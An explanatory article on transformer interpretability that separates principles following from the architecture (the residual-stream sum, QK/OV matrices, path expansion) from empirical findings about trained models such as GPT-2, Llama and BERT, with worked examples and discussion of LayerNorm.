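# Which interpretability principles follow from transformer architecture and which are empirical claims

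## What counts as an architectural identity in a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. Most of this research concerns transformers, the networks behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer's designers choose its architecture, which fixes the sizes of its matrices and the order of its multiplications and additions. Training then adjusts the numbers in those matrices, called weights, until the network predicts text well.

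Interpretability researchers rely on a small set of general principles about transformers, some of which follow from the architecture. For instance, algebra shows that every layer adds its output to a running total, whatever values training gives the matrices. Other principles describe what training did, and only measurement can establish them. One is that layers communicate over separate channels, which could have turned out false. Anyone who confuses the two kinds of principle may accept a claim because of algebra that doesn't support it.

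Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave many of the principles their present wording in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They wanted to reverse-engineer transformers the way a programmer turns a compiled program back into readable source code, and they began with toy models of two layers or fewer. Later work still uses their vocabulary. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts inside models, describes a field that "has coalesced around a particular interpretation" of the architecture, and credits the 2021 paper with its central idea. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still follow the 2021 paper in explaining how a transformer computes.

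### One pass through GPT-2 small

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, introduced GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The smallest, GPT-2 small, is far weaker than today's commercial models, but it is a convenient running example because it has all the standard parts. It has 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each layer, vectors of 768 numbers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and room for 1,024 tokens of text. These dimensions match the default GPT-2 configuration published by Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models.

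Tokens are words or pieces of words. For each token in the prompt, the model takes a column of 768 numbers from its embedding matrix and adds a second learned column for the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

Each of the 12 layers makes two additions to the stream. Write x for the stream, Attn for the attention layer, MLP for the multilayer perceptron and LN for layer normalisation:

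x′ = x + Attn(LN(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(LN(x′))

The next layer starts from x″. Layer normalisation takes the 768 numbers at one position, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset to each. This makes training easier by keeping the numbers at a manageable scale. In GPT-2, it normalises the copy that an attention or MLP layer receives and leaves the stream itself unchanged.

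The attention layer moves information between positions, and its 12 heads work in parallel. Call the normalised copy of the stream at position i u_i. For every position j up to and including i, a head computes a score

s_ij = (W_Q u_i) · (W_K u_j) / 8

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices and 8 is the square root of the head's width, 64. A function known as softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which gives attention weights A_ij that are positive and add up to one. Positions after i get no weight, because a mask removes them. The head then adds to the stream at position i the vector

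W_O (Σ_j A_ij W_V u_j)

where W_V and W_O are its value and output matrices. Two matrix products summarise the head. The QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, scores which positions attend to which, and the OV matrix, W_O W_V, fixes what the head copies from one position to another.

The MLP layer treats each position separately. It multiplies u_i by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, the neurons, and passes each through GELU, a curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large negative ones to nearly zero. A second matrix brings the result back to 768 numbers. After the twelfth layer comes one last normalisation, and then the unembedding matrix turns the vector at each position into 50,257 numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary. These are the logits, and softmax converts them into probabilities for the next token. (GPT-2 also has constant bias vectors at most of these steps,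 which the formulas here leave out.)

| Part of GPT-2 small | How many | Matrices (rows × columns) |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 1 | 768 × 50,257 |
| Position embedding | 1 | 768 × 1,024 |
| Attention head | 144 (12 in each layer) | query, key and value: 64 × 768 each; output: 768 × 64 |
| MLP layer | 12 | in: 3,072 × 768; out: 768 × 3,072 |
| Unembedding | 1 | 50,257 × 768 |

### Four kinds of claim

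An *architectural identity* holds for every setting of the weights and every input. In GPT-2 small, for example, changing the seventh token of a prompt cannot change the logits at the first six positions, whatever the weights, because the attention mask gives later positions zero weight and no other step moves information between positions. We can know this without running the model, and a programmer who saw it fail would look for a bug. The running total in the residual stream is another identity. At the end of GPT-2 small, the stream at any position equals the sum of the token embedding, the position embedding, 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs and some constant biases. Rounding in the hardware's arithmetic makes the two sides of such an equation differ very slightly.

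A *conditional identity* becomes exact when certain quantities that the model computes at run time are held at the values they took on a given input. Suppose a head at the last position attends only to tokens 2 and 5, with scores of 1.85 and 1. The attention weights are about 0.7 and 0.3, so the head's output is 0.7 times the OV matrix applied to u_2, plus 0.3 times the OV matrix applied to u_5. If u_2 doubles while the attention weights are held fixed, the first term doubles exactly, because the output is linear in the head's input. If the head recomputes its weights, the score for token 2 also doubles, to 3.7, and the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06. The first term then grows by a factor of about 2.7, and the second shrinks to about a fifth of its original size. Elhage and colleagues deliberately hold attention fixed by imagining two runs of a model, recording every attention pattern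 in the first and imposing those patterns in the second. In their toy models, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens. This result is exact, but it describes a model whose attention cannot respond to changes in the input.

A *possibility claim* asserts that some setting of the weights would give the network a certain property. For example, the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small could write into 12 mutually orthogonal subspaces, meaning sets of directions at right angles to one another, because each head writes into at most 64 dimensions and the stream has 768, which is 12 times 64. To prove this, let the first head's output matrix write only to coordinates 1 to 64 of the stream, the second head's only to coordinates 65 to 128, and so on. This proof does not show whether training ever produces anything similar. The same arithmetic also gives an impossibility, which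 is an identity because it holds for all weights. The model's 144 heads cannot all write into mutually orthogonal 64-dimensional subspaces, because that would take 9,216 dimensions, 12 times what the stream has.

An *empirical claim* is about a network's trained weights or how the network behaves with them. *Talking Heads* (2024) examined a mechanism that two trained language models use to suppress particular items in a context. It reported that the models write features into low-rank subspaces of the residual stream, meaning a few of the many available directions, and that later layers read the features from those subspaces. One of these subspaces, in GPT-2, has three dimensions. Nothing in the table above requires this arrangement, so it could only be found by examining trained models, and the result covers only the models and tasks studied.

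These kinds of claim also differ in what would refute them. A single set of weights that violates an identity refutes it, even if no training run would ever produce those weights. Trained networks that lack a property, however many there are, do not refute the claim that a transformer can have it. An empirical claim can be true of GPT-2 and false of its successors.

### The mixture in the 2021 account

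Elhage and colleagues present identities and possibility claims side by side in their account of the residual stream, often within a paragraph, but their wording is more careful than that of many later summaries. They state an identity when they write that the stream "is simply the sum" of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. They then use "can" to make two possibility claims, that layers "can send different information to different layers by storing it in different subspaces" and that heads, being narrow, "can very easily write to completely disjoint subspaces and not interact".

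"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also reports measurements. In wide models, the embedding and unembedding matrices concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, from which the paper infers that most dimensions are "free" for other layers. It also reports "hints" that some neurons and heads clear space in the stream by reading a signal and writing out its negative. The evidence is that some neurons have input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions, and that some heads attend mainly to the present token and have large negative eigenvalues in their OV matrices, so that what they write partly reverses what they read. The paper allows that these neurons and heads may delete information only in some cases.

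"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also makes a claim that is harder to classify, that information a layer adds to a subspace persists "unless another layer actively deletes it". This is exact as a statement about the sum in the residual stream, since a term stays in the total whatever else is added. But the information can persist in the sum without remaining readable, because later layers can write to the same directions without deleting anything, and a later component may then struggle to distinguish the old signal from the new. How often that happens depends on the weights.

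Later summaries tend to drop the hedges from earlier claims. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) summarises the 2021 view as one in which heads "read from and write to specific subspaces". In one sense this is true for any weights, because a head's output always lies in the span of the 64 columns of its output matrix, which is a specific subspace even if the matrix is random. The stronger reading, that heads use separate subspaces and so don't interfere with each other, needs evidence from trained models. Readers who have followed the proof of the weaker claim can easily end up believing the stronger one.

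A correction to the paper shows what exposure to evidence means in practice, because it changed part of the account of what a toy model had learned but none of the identities. The correction fixed a bug, found after publication, in the paper's own library for speeding up matrix calculations. The code reordered a product of matrices in a way that is valid for eigenvalues but not for the intended quantity, a measure of how far heads in the model's second layer read what heads in the first had written. The corrected diagram showed more interaction between heads. Two of the model's induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, turned out to rely on an additional first-layer head. The paper doesn't claim to have discovered the identities. It says that its mathematical observations, for the most part, "aren't in themselves novel", and that its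 contribution is to use them for interpretability.

An architectural identity can also mislead when it seems to justify a method. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, examines the common claim that the stream is linear because it is a sum. Suppose a researcher adds a vector v to the stream halfway through the network, a standard way of steering a model's behaviour. The stream at the end is not the old sum plus v, because every later layer now reads a different input and most of them respond non-linearly, so the later terms of the sum change too. The note adds that a network with no residual connections is "linear" in the same sense, with a weight of one on the latest layer's output and zero on the rest. It recommends justifying steering and similar methods by their empirical results rather than by the architecture, which seems right.

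Researchers disagree about whether the architecture alone implies that concepts correspond to linear directions. Barez and colleagues list this idea among hypotheses that are "not yet rigorously proven" and cite counterexamples. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that such directions are necessary in any model whose parts communicate through linear interfaces, whereas earlier theoretical work had attributed them to the training objective and the tendencies of gradient descent. If the argument for necessity held for every setting of the weights, the claim would be an identity and the counterexamples would have to be mistakes. If it holds only for weights that already predict text well, the claim still depends on training.

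### Identities belong to a specification

An architectural identity holds for every setting of the weights in a given architecture, but it may fail if the architecture changes. The original 2017 transformer and the first GPT model normalised the stream itself after each addition. Their stream is not the plain sum of earlier outputs, because every layer rescales the total so far. In GPT-2, OpenAI moved the normalisation to the input of each attention and MLP layer, which made the plain sum exact.

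Recent designs have disturbed it again. *mHC* (2025) replaces the single stream with several parallel ones and has the network mix them at every layer. If the rows of a matrix X are the parallel streams at one position, a layer F acts as

next X = H_res X + H_postᵀ F(H_pre X)

where H_pre blends the streams into one input, H_post distributes the output across them, and H_res mixes the streams with each other. In an ordinary transformer there is one row, and all three mappings equal one. In the new design, what layer 3 wrote reaches layer 10 only after passing through the mixing matrices in between, so the plain sum turns into a weighted one. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a language model with four such streams, describes mappings that depend on the token. The weights in the sum are then themselves run-time quantities, and what was an identity in GPT-2 has become a conditional identity.

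*Depth Memory* (2026) compares several ways of mixing information across depth, including this one, each with its own rule for reading and writing. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability techniques assume a single stream, so they do not transfer directly to models with multiple streams.

A design change can also make a property architectural. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* splits the stream to keep information derived from the tokens themselves separate from information derived from context, and it restricts mixing between channels, which in the paper's words "enforces separation by design". Any separation the restriction guarantees is present before training, whereas in an ordinary transformer researchers have to look for such separation in the trained weights.

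Simplified specifications need the same caution. Elhage and colleagues derive most of their equations for transformers that have only attention layers, without MLP layers, biases or normalisation. Leaving out biases loses nothing, since a stream dimension that always equals one can reproduce their effect. Normalisation can be merged into the neighbouring matrices only "up to a variable scaling", and MLP layers cannot be merged at all. So the sum of layer outputs carries over to GPT-2 small unchanged, but fixing the attention patterns is no longer enough to make the logits linear in the tokens. That also requires fixed normalisation scales and some further condition on the 12 MLP layers.

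## The residual sum, attention heads and the expansion into paths

The exact results are easiest to derive for the attention-only transformers of Elhage and colleagues, without normalisation. In these models, a token's position affects only queries and keys, so the residual stream starts as just the token embedding.

### The stream and the attention layer as sums

Write x⁰ for the stream before the first layer, x¹ and x² for the stream after each of the first two layers, and a¹ and a² for those layers' outputs. Because each layer adds its output to the stream it received,

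x¹ = x⁰ + a¹

x² = x¹ + a² = x⁰ + a¹ + a²

and after L layers the stream is the embedding plus L outputs. The derivation uses nothing about what a layer computes, so it also covers MLP layers. The terms still depend on one another, because the second layer computes a² from a stream that already contains a¹.

The output of each attention layer is itself a sum over heads, although the original 2017 transformer paper describes it differently. There, each head produces a short vector r, the layer stacks these vectors end to end, and one large output matrix multiplies the stack. In GPT-2 small, 12 vectors of 64 numbers make a stack of 768. Cut the output matrix into 12 blocks of 64 columns, one for each head, and the ordinary rule for matrix multiplication gives

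[W_O¹ W_O² … W_O¹²] × [r¹; r²; …; r¹²] = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + … + W_O¹² r¹²

The stacked version and the sum are the same computation, though the stacked version runs faster on hardware and the sum is easier to reason about. Each head has its own softmax and all of them read the same stream, so no head can affect the output of another head in its layer. Training can still make heads depend on one another in a looser sense. Elhage and colleagues note that a head may give a token zero weight because another head already attends to that token and performs the same function.

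In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) worked out the sum for BERT, a 2018 language model, and called the result a "re-framing". They split the model's final vector at each position into an embedding term, an attention term, an MLP term and a bias term, and checked that the four added up to the real output to within 10⁻⁷, as they must if the algebra is correct. The sizes of the terms, however, depended on training. They defined a term's share as its dot product with the total, divided by the squared length of the total, so that the shares add up to one. The embedding dominated at first but had a share of only 0.045 by the last layer. The biases made up as much as 23% of the output. Attention's average share never exceeded 0.3 at any layer, while the MLP term's share was 0.4 or more at most layers. Part of this gap is probably due to BERT rescaling the stream after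 every addition, because the MLP outputs pass through fewer rescalings than the attention outputs do.

### Two matrices for each head

Without normalisation a head reads x_j itself, and because the attention weights A_ij are single numbers, the order of its operations can change:

W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The value and output matrices therefore act only through their product, the OV matrix. The query and key matrices act only through the QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, because (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) equals x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j. So where a head moves information from is separate from what it moves. If two positions attend to the same source with equal weight, that source contributes the same vector to both through the head.

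In GPT-2 small, each head's OV matrix is 768 by 768, but its rank (the number of independent directions its output can take) is at most 64, because everything it carries passes through the head's 64 internal dimensions. An OV matrix with rank 64 ignores 704 of the 768 dimensions of its input. The QK matrix also has rank at most 64, so a head can compare two positions along at most 64 directions of the residual stream. These limits hold for every setting of the weights.

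The matrices inside a head have no fixed meaning one at a time. Suppose someone multiplies W_V by a 64 × 64 rotation matrix R, and multiplies W_O on the right by Rᵀ, which undoes the rotation. Then

(W_O Rᵀ)(R W_V) = W_O W_V

and the head writes exactly what it wrote before. Rotating the queries and keys together also changes nothing, because (R W_Q)ᵀ(R W_K) = W_Qᵀ W_K. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use this cancellation for any two linear layers in a row, and point out that a non-linear function applied to each coordinate between them would break it. A head has no such function in its internal space, since attention multiplies a whole value vector by one number.

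The cancellation works for any invertible matrix, provided that the partner matrix takes the matching inverse. A head's value and output matrices contain 98,304 numbers, but 4,096 (64 × 64) of their degrees of freedom have no effect outside the head. A report that the seventeenth dimension of a head's key vector represents plural nouns describes an arbitrary choice of axes, because a rotated head with a different seventeenth dimension computes the same function. Statements about the QK and OV matrices do not depend on that choice.

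### Multiplying out the layers

Holding the attention patterns fixed makes every layer linear, and linear layers can be multiplied out. A little notation helps here. Let A ⊗ W stand for the operation that applies the matrix W to the vector at each position and mixes the positions according to the pattern A. Two such operations in a row make a third:

(A₂ ⊗ W₂)(A₁ ⊗ W₁) = A₂A₁ ⊗ W₂W₁

Write W_E for the embedding matrix, W_U for the unembedding matrix, OV_h for the OV matrix of head h, t for the tokens and Id for the operation that changes nothing. The logits of a one-layer model are

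W_U (Id + Σ_h A_h ⊗ OV_h) W_E t = W_U W_E t + Σ_h (A_h ⊗ W_U OV_h W_E) t

The left side has one factor for each stage of the model, and the right side has one term for each route from input to output. Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. The first term, the direct path, skips the heads. It moves no information between positions, so it can only adjust the next token's probability based on the current token, such as by making "Obama" more likely after "Barack". Each of the other terms passes through one head, and its matrix W_U OV_h W_E gives, for each pair of tokens, how much attending to one changes the logit of the other. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, so the term is hard to read even though it is exact.

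The expansion has consequences that a person can check by eye. In a one-layer model, the strength of a head's attention depends on the source token and the current token, while its effect on the logits depends on the source token and the candidate next token. No part of a single head depends on all three together. Suppose a head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" to produce "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Whatever its weights, the same head must also raise "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", and the model can only correct the error through some other path. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in trained one-layer models. They also found that 10 of the 12 heads in one of these models mostly copied, meaning they raised the probability of the tokens they attended to. The algebra does not require a head to copy, and randomly initialised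 heads show no such tendency.

A two-layer model has one more factor to multiply out. With h₁ running over the first layer's heads and h₂ over the second's, the operation that turns tokens into logits is

W_U W_E

+ Σ_h₁ A_h₁ ⊗ W_U OV_h₁ W_E

+ Σ_h₂ A_h₂ ⊗ W_U OV_h₂ W_E

+ Σ_h₂ Σ_h₁ A_h₂ A_h₁ ⊗ W_U OV_h₂ OV_h₁ W_E

The terms in the last line pass through a head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues call them virtual attention heads because each has its own attention pattern and OV matrix, made by multiplying those of the two real heads. If both real heads attend to the previous token, together they carry information from two tokens back.

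A very small model illustrates the arithmetic. Its stream has two numbers, and each layer has one head of width one. The prompt has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1).

- The first layer's head reads the first number in the stream and adds twice its value to the second number.
- The second layer's head reads the second number and adds three times its value to the first.
- At the second position, the first layer's head gives the two tokens attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the second layer's head gives them 0.5 each. At the first position, both heads can attend only to the first token.
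- The unembedding row for the candidate token is (1, 2), so its logit is the first number in the stream plus twice the second.

In an ordinary run, the first layer's head adds (0, 2) at the first position and (0, 1.5) at the second. The streams are now (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). The second layer's head averages 2 and 2.5 to get 2.25, and adds (6.75, 0) at the second position. The stream there ends as (6.75, 2.5), and the candidate's logit is 6.75 + 5 = 11.75. The four paths give the same total:

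| Path to the logit at the second position | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Direct path | 2 |
| First layer's head only | 3 |
| Second layer's head only | 1.5 |
| First layer's head, then second layer's head | 5.25 |
| Total | 11.75 |

We can also calculate the fourth row as a virtual head. The head's attention weight on the first token is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.875. The product of the two OV matrices multiplies the first number in the embedding by 6, which gives 5.25.

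If the second layer's head reads the first number in the stream instead of the second, the longest path contributes exactly zero, because the first layer's head writes nothing there, and the total drops to 6.5. The model still has four paths, and their contributions still add up exactly to the total. Whether the longest path contributes the most or nothing depends entirely on the weights.

Fixing the attention patterns also hides how the second layer's patterns depend on what the first layer wrote to the stream. If the first layer has 12 heads, that stream is a sum of 13 terms. Each second-layer attention score compares two such sums, so it expands into 13 × 13 = 169 terms. Elhage and colleagues call it Q-composition when an earlier head's output changes the queries, K-composition when it changes the keys, and V-composition when it changes the values. Only V-composition produces a virtual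 head. Induction heads depend on K-composition. An earlier head marks each position with the token that came before it, and the induction head uses those marks to find the place to copy from. In the expansion of the logits, an induction head looks like a path through a single head, even though it needs the earlier head to find its target.

### Virtual weights

Path expansion can start and end at any two components. Multiplying a later component's read matrix by an earlier component's write matrix gives a matrix of virtual weights, which Elhage and colleagues define for any pair of layers, adjacent or not. In the small model above, the virtual weight from the first layer's head to the values of the second is 0 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. In the altered version it is 1 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0, which is why the longest path disappeared.

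For two MLP layers of GPT-2 small, the product has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, about 9.4 million, one for each pair of neurons. The two matrices being multiplied have only 4.7 million entries in total, so the virtual weights cannot all vary freely. Their matrix has a rank of at most 768, the width of the residual stream.

A virtual weight describes the direct connection between two components and leaves out whatever passes through the layers between them. This description is exact in a model without normalisation, but a large virtual weight does not imply that the model uses the connection. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrote a trained one-layer model of 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights, and removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats.

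### Counting the paths

At each layer of an attention-only model, a path either skips the layer or goes through one of its heads. With H heads in each of L layers, there are (1 + H)^L paths. Two layers of 12 heads give 13² = 169 paths, made up of the direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 through two. Twelve such layers give 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, derived this sum before the framework paper, which credits them. By their formula, the number of paths that go through exactly k heads is the number of ways to choose k layers out of L, multiplied by H^k. With 12 layers of 12 heads, about 77% of all paths go through 11 or 12 heads, and only 144 paths go through a single head. These counts are the same for every setting of the weights, even if all the heads write nothing, so they don't show that long paths dominate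 the output.

Dong and colleagues argue instead that networks with skip connections rely heavily on short paths. They prove that in a network of attention layers without skip connections or MLPs, the vectors at different positions become identical extremely quickly as depth increases, if the weights are small enough. Longer paths would then carry almost no information about which token stood where. From this they infer that networks with skip connections behave like "an ensemble of weakly-dependent shallow networks".

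The theorem covers only networks without skip connections, where the stream that feeds each softmax is itself collapsing. With skip connections the stream need not collapse, so the attention patterns along a long path can stay varied. The paper describes the equivalent upper bound for networks with skip connections as "vacuously large", and proves that infinitely many settings of the weights avoid the collapse altogether. The theorem therefore does not establish which paths carry the computation in a trained model, and this has to be measured.

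### Removing paths by length

Elhage and colleagues made such a measurement on a trained two-layer model. Their method runs the model several times on the same text, because a path is not stored anywhere in the network and so cannot be set to zero directly. The first run is normal, and its attention patterns are reused in all the others. In the second run, they record each head's output but don't add it to the stream, so the logits come from the direct path alone. In the third, they add the outputs recorded in the second. The heads computed those outputs from the bare embeddings, so this run includes all paths through one head and none through two. Each further run adds the previous run's recorded outputs and includes paths one head longer.

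Applied to the small model above, the method would give logits of 2, then 6.5, then the full 11.75. On real text, the drop in loss from one run to the next measures how much the newly added paths help. In the trained two-layer model, the virtual heads had "a pretty small marginal effect", even though they make up most of the terms. Splitting the single-head paths by layer suggested that the second layer's heads were the ones worth studying. The later correction to the paper affected one diagram but not this experiment.

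The experiment tests only V-composition, because it reuses the attention patterns from a normal run and so leaves Q- and K-composition intact. A model can therefore lose very little performance when its virtual heads are removed and still depend heavily on composition between its layers, as this one does through its induction heads. The framework paper also warns that virtual heads may matter more in larger models.

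### Residual image networks and the word "ensemble"

The idea of unrolling a network into paths came to transformers from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied residual networks, image classifiers in which each module adds its output to its input, as a transformer layer does. For three modules f₁, f₂ and f₃ and an input y₀, the output is

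y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

Data can enter or skip each module, so there are 2³ = 8 routes through three modules and 2ⁿ through n. This unrolled view is exact but weaker than the path expansion of an attention-only transformer. The modules are non-linear, so f₃ applied to a sum is not the sum of f₃ applied to each part. The output of the three modules is a sum of four terms that does not split further into eight contributions, one per route.

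In their experiments, Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer network with 54 modules on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then removed modules without retraining. Deleting any single module made no noticeable difference, except that deleting one of the few that reduce the image's resolution had a modest effect. In VGG, an older design without skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. As they removed more modules from the residual network, or swapped more pairs, its error rose smoothly. With 10 modules removed, the error was around 20%, compared with about 6% for an intact network of the same size. With 20 removed, performance fell severely.

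Veit and colleagues explain the resilience by counting paths. Deleting a module leaves half of the paths intact, whereas deleting a layer of VGG cuts the only one. But path counts can't explain why deleting a resolution-reducing module does more damage, because deleting any module removes exactly half of the paths. A residual network can also have weights that make it as fragile as VGG. If each module computes f(x) = g(x) − x, then x + f(x) = g(x), and the skip connection no longer preserves the input. Such a network still has 2ⁿ paths, but deleting a module would hurt it as much as deleting a layer hurts a plain network. The resilience is therefore a property of trained networks that the unrolled view helps explain but does not imply.

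Veit and colleagues also tested which routes matter during training. In a network of 54 modules, the number of routes of each length follows a binomial distribution, and more than 95% of routes pass through 19 to 35 modules. They sampled individual routes and measured how much gradient (the signal that training uses to adjust weights) reached the input along each one. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with length. When they multiplied the typical gradient at each length by the number of routes of that length, almost all of the total came from routes of 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45% of all routes. They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active at each step, which kept the routes short. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that training can work without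 long routes, but it concerns gradients, and a finished network's predictions could still depend on longer routes.

In machine learning, an ensemble is usually a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Routes through one network share modules and cannot run separately. Veit and colleagues acknowledge that residual networks are "not strict ensembles". They base the comparison on one shared property, which is that performance changes smoothly with the number of members. Other systems have that property too. If each module makes a small correction to the stream, error also rises smoothly as modules are removed, because removing a few leaves the inputs of the rest nearly unchanged.

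A follow-up paper, *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), trained a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block and reached an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, close to the 6.61% and 6.37% of two 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters. The paper offers this as support for the ensemble view. The result shows that a shallow, wide network can match a deep one, but the deep one might reach the same accuracy by other means. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) gave a theoretical account in which the networks "display a dynamic ensemble behavior" that changes over the course of training. In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues wrote without qualification that residual networks "work as ensembles of shallow networks", using the claim to introduce a purely algebraic path expansion.

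### Which depths carry the computation in language models

Later experiments on language models have mostly tested whole layers, because single paths are too numerous and can't be separated once MLP layers are present. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) shuffled, merged and removed blocks of pretrained models, where a block is one attention layer with its MLP layer. Shuffling long stretches of blocks had surprisingly little effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Shuffling neighbouring blocks did less harm than shuffling distant ones. The paper also ran pairs of neighbouring blocks in parallel, on the same input. This removes only the routes from the first block into the second, so it is close to a direct test of whether the two compose. The small loss in performance suggests that many neighbours depend on each other only weakly.

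Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B and obtained similar results with other Llama and Qwen models. They first compared the size of each layer's output with the size of the stream it joins. The ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline would occur even without training, because in a network with random weights every layer's output has about the same expected size while the stream keeps growing. But this doesn't explain the abrupt drop at the midpoint, which must come from training.

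They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of all later layers changed. The outputs changed a great deal when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network, but little when it was in the second half. The late layers still mattered just as much for the token being predicted. When a layer was skipped only at earlier positions, the second half of the network had almost no influence on later positions, apart from a few layers near the top. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers make largely independent adjustments to the current prediction and produce few intermediate results for other layers to use. Most of these measurements come from ten randomly chosen problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, which limits their precision, but the contrast between the two halves is large.

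Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use more depth on harder problems, as they should if they build long chains of computation when needed. The tests covered competition mathematics of increasing difficulty and questions that require several facts in sequence. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended the comparison to the Qwen 2.5 family. The fraction of layers in effective use stayed about the same as the models grew, and differed little between everyday language questions and competition mathematics. Versions trained to reason at length before answering showed no significant increase either. These versions write out their reasoning, so they can carry intermediate results forward by generating more tokens, which measurements of depth within a single pass do not capture.

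Some layers still build on earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues also subtracted a single layer's contribution from the input of each later layer in turn, without letting the change spread any further. This roughly measures each direct connection separately, in a model where virtual weights alone would be inexact. When they looked only at effects on later tokens, most pairs of layers showed almost no effect and a few showed a strong one, as one would expect from mechanisms like induction heads. Strongly connected layers were not always close together.

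## Conditions on exact decomposition: normalisation, non-linear layers and newer designs

Path expansion in the toy models required only fixed attention patterns. GPT-2 small also has 25 normalisation steps and 12 MLP layers, which add further conditions. Some recent designs change the residual sum.

### The part of normalisation that does not fold away

For a stream vector x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, layer normalisation computes

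LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

where γ is the learned gain, β is the learned offset and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Everything here except the division by σ folds into neighbouring weights. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix C, with 1 − 1/768 on its diagonal and −1/768 everywhere else. The gain is a diagonal matrix Γ. So for any matrix W that reads the normalised vector,

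W LN(x) = (1/σ) (W Γ C) x + W β

A researcher can replace W with W Γ C and add W β to the bias without changing the model's output. RMSNorm, a common alternative, does not subtract the mean or add an offset, so only its gain needs to be folded into W.

The scale σ depends on every contribution to the stream at once. If x is a sum of contributions c₁, c₂ and so on, then

768 σ² = Σ_k |C c_k|² + 2 Σ_{j<k} (C c_j) · (C c_k)

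The second sum has a term for every pair of contributions, so σ cannot be divided into a separate share for each contribution. Suppose the stream consists of two contributions at right angles, with lengths 3 and 4. Their sum has length 5, so normalisation (to length 1, for simplicity) shrinks the first contribution to 3/5. If the component that wrote the second contribution outputs zero instead, the total length drops to 3 and the first contribution has length 1 after normalisation. Every layer that reads the stream then receives a signal two thirds stronger from the first component, even though that component's output has not changed.

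With σ fixed, the normalised stream is again a sum over components. Researchers call this freezing the scale, and they do it in two ways. Some record σ at each position during a run and reuse those values. This reproduces that run exactly, and the assumption matters only when they ask what would happen if a component's output changed, since the real model would then recompute σ. Others replace σ with a constant averaged over many tokens, which is inexact even for the original run. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that σ varies little between runs except at the first position and at end-of-text tokens, where it is much larger.

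Freezing the normalisation scale at its recorded value can also cause large errors. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared two estimates of each attention head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token in GPT-2 small. One used the recorded scale, and the other subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and normalised again. Over 1,000 sequences, the average gap between the estimates was 49% of the average effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

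Algebra explains how the gap can be so large. Write r for the final stream, c for the head's output and σ′ for the scale after its removal. Leaving out the mean and gain, the two estimates differ by

(r − c) (1/σ − 1/σ′)

before the unembedding. This is the rest of the stream, slightly rescaled. If the rest of the stream is a hundred times as long as the head's output, a 1% change in scale produces a discrepancy about as long as the head's own contribution. (The same rescaling plays a part in self-repair, where other components seem to compensate for a missing one.)

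### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If σ matters little to what a model computes, it should be possible to replace every σ with a constant. Heimersheim did this in GPT-2 small by freezing the normalisation layers one at a time, with a little further training after each step. This used about 500 million tokens and took about two hours on a single GPU. Freezing all the layers at once broke the model irreparably, and its loss stayed far above 20 or became NaN.

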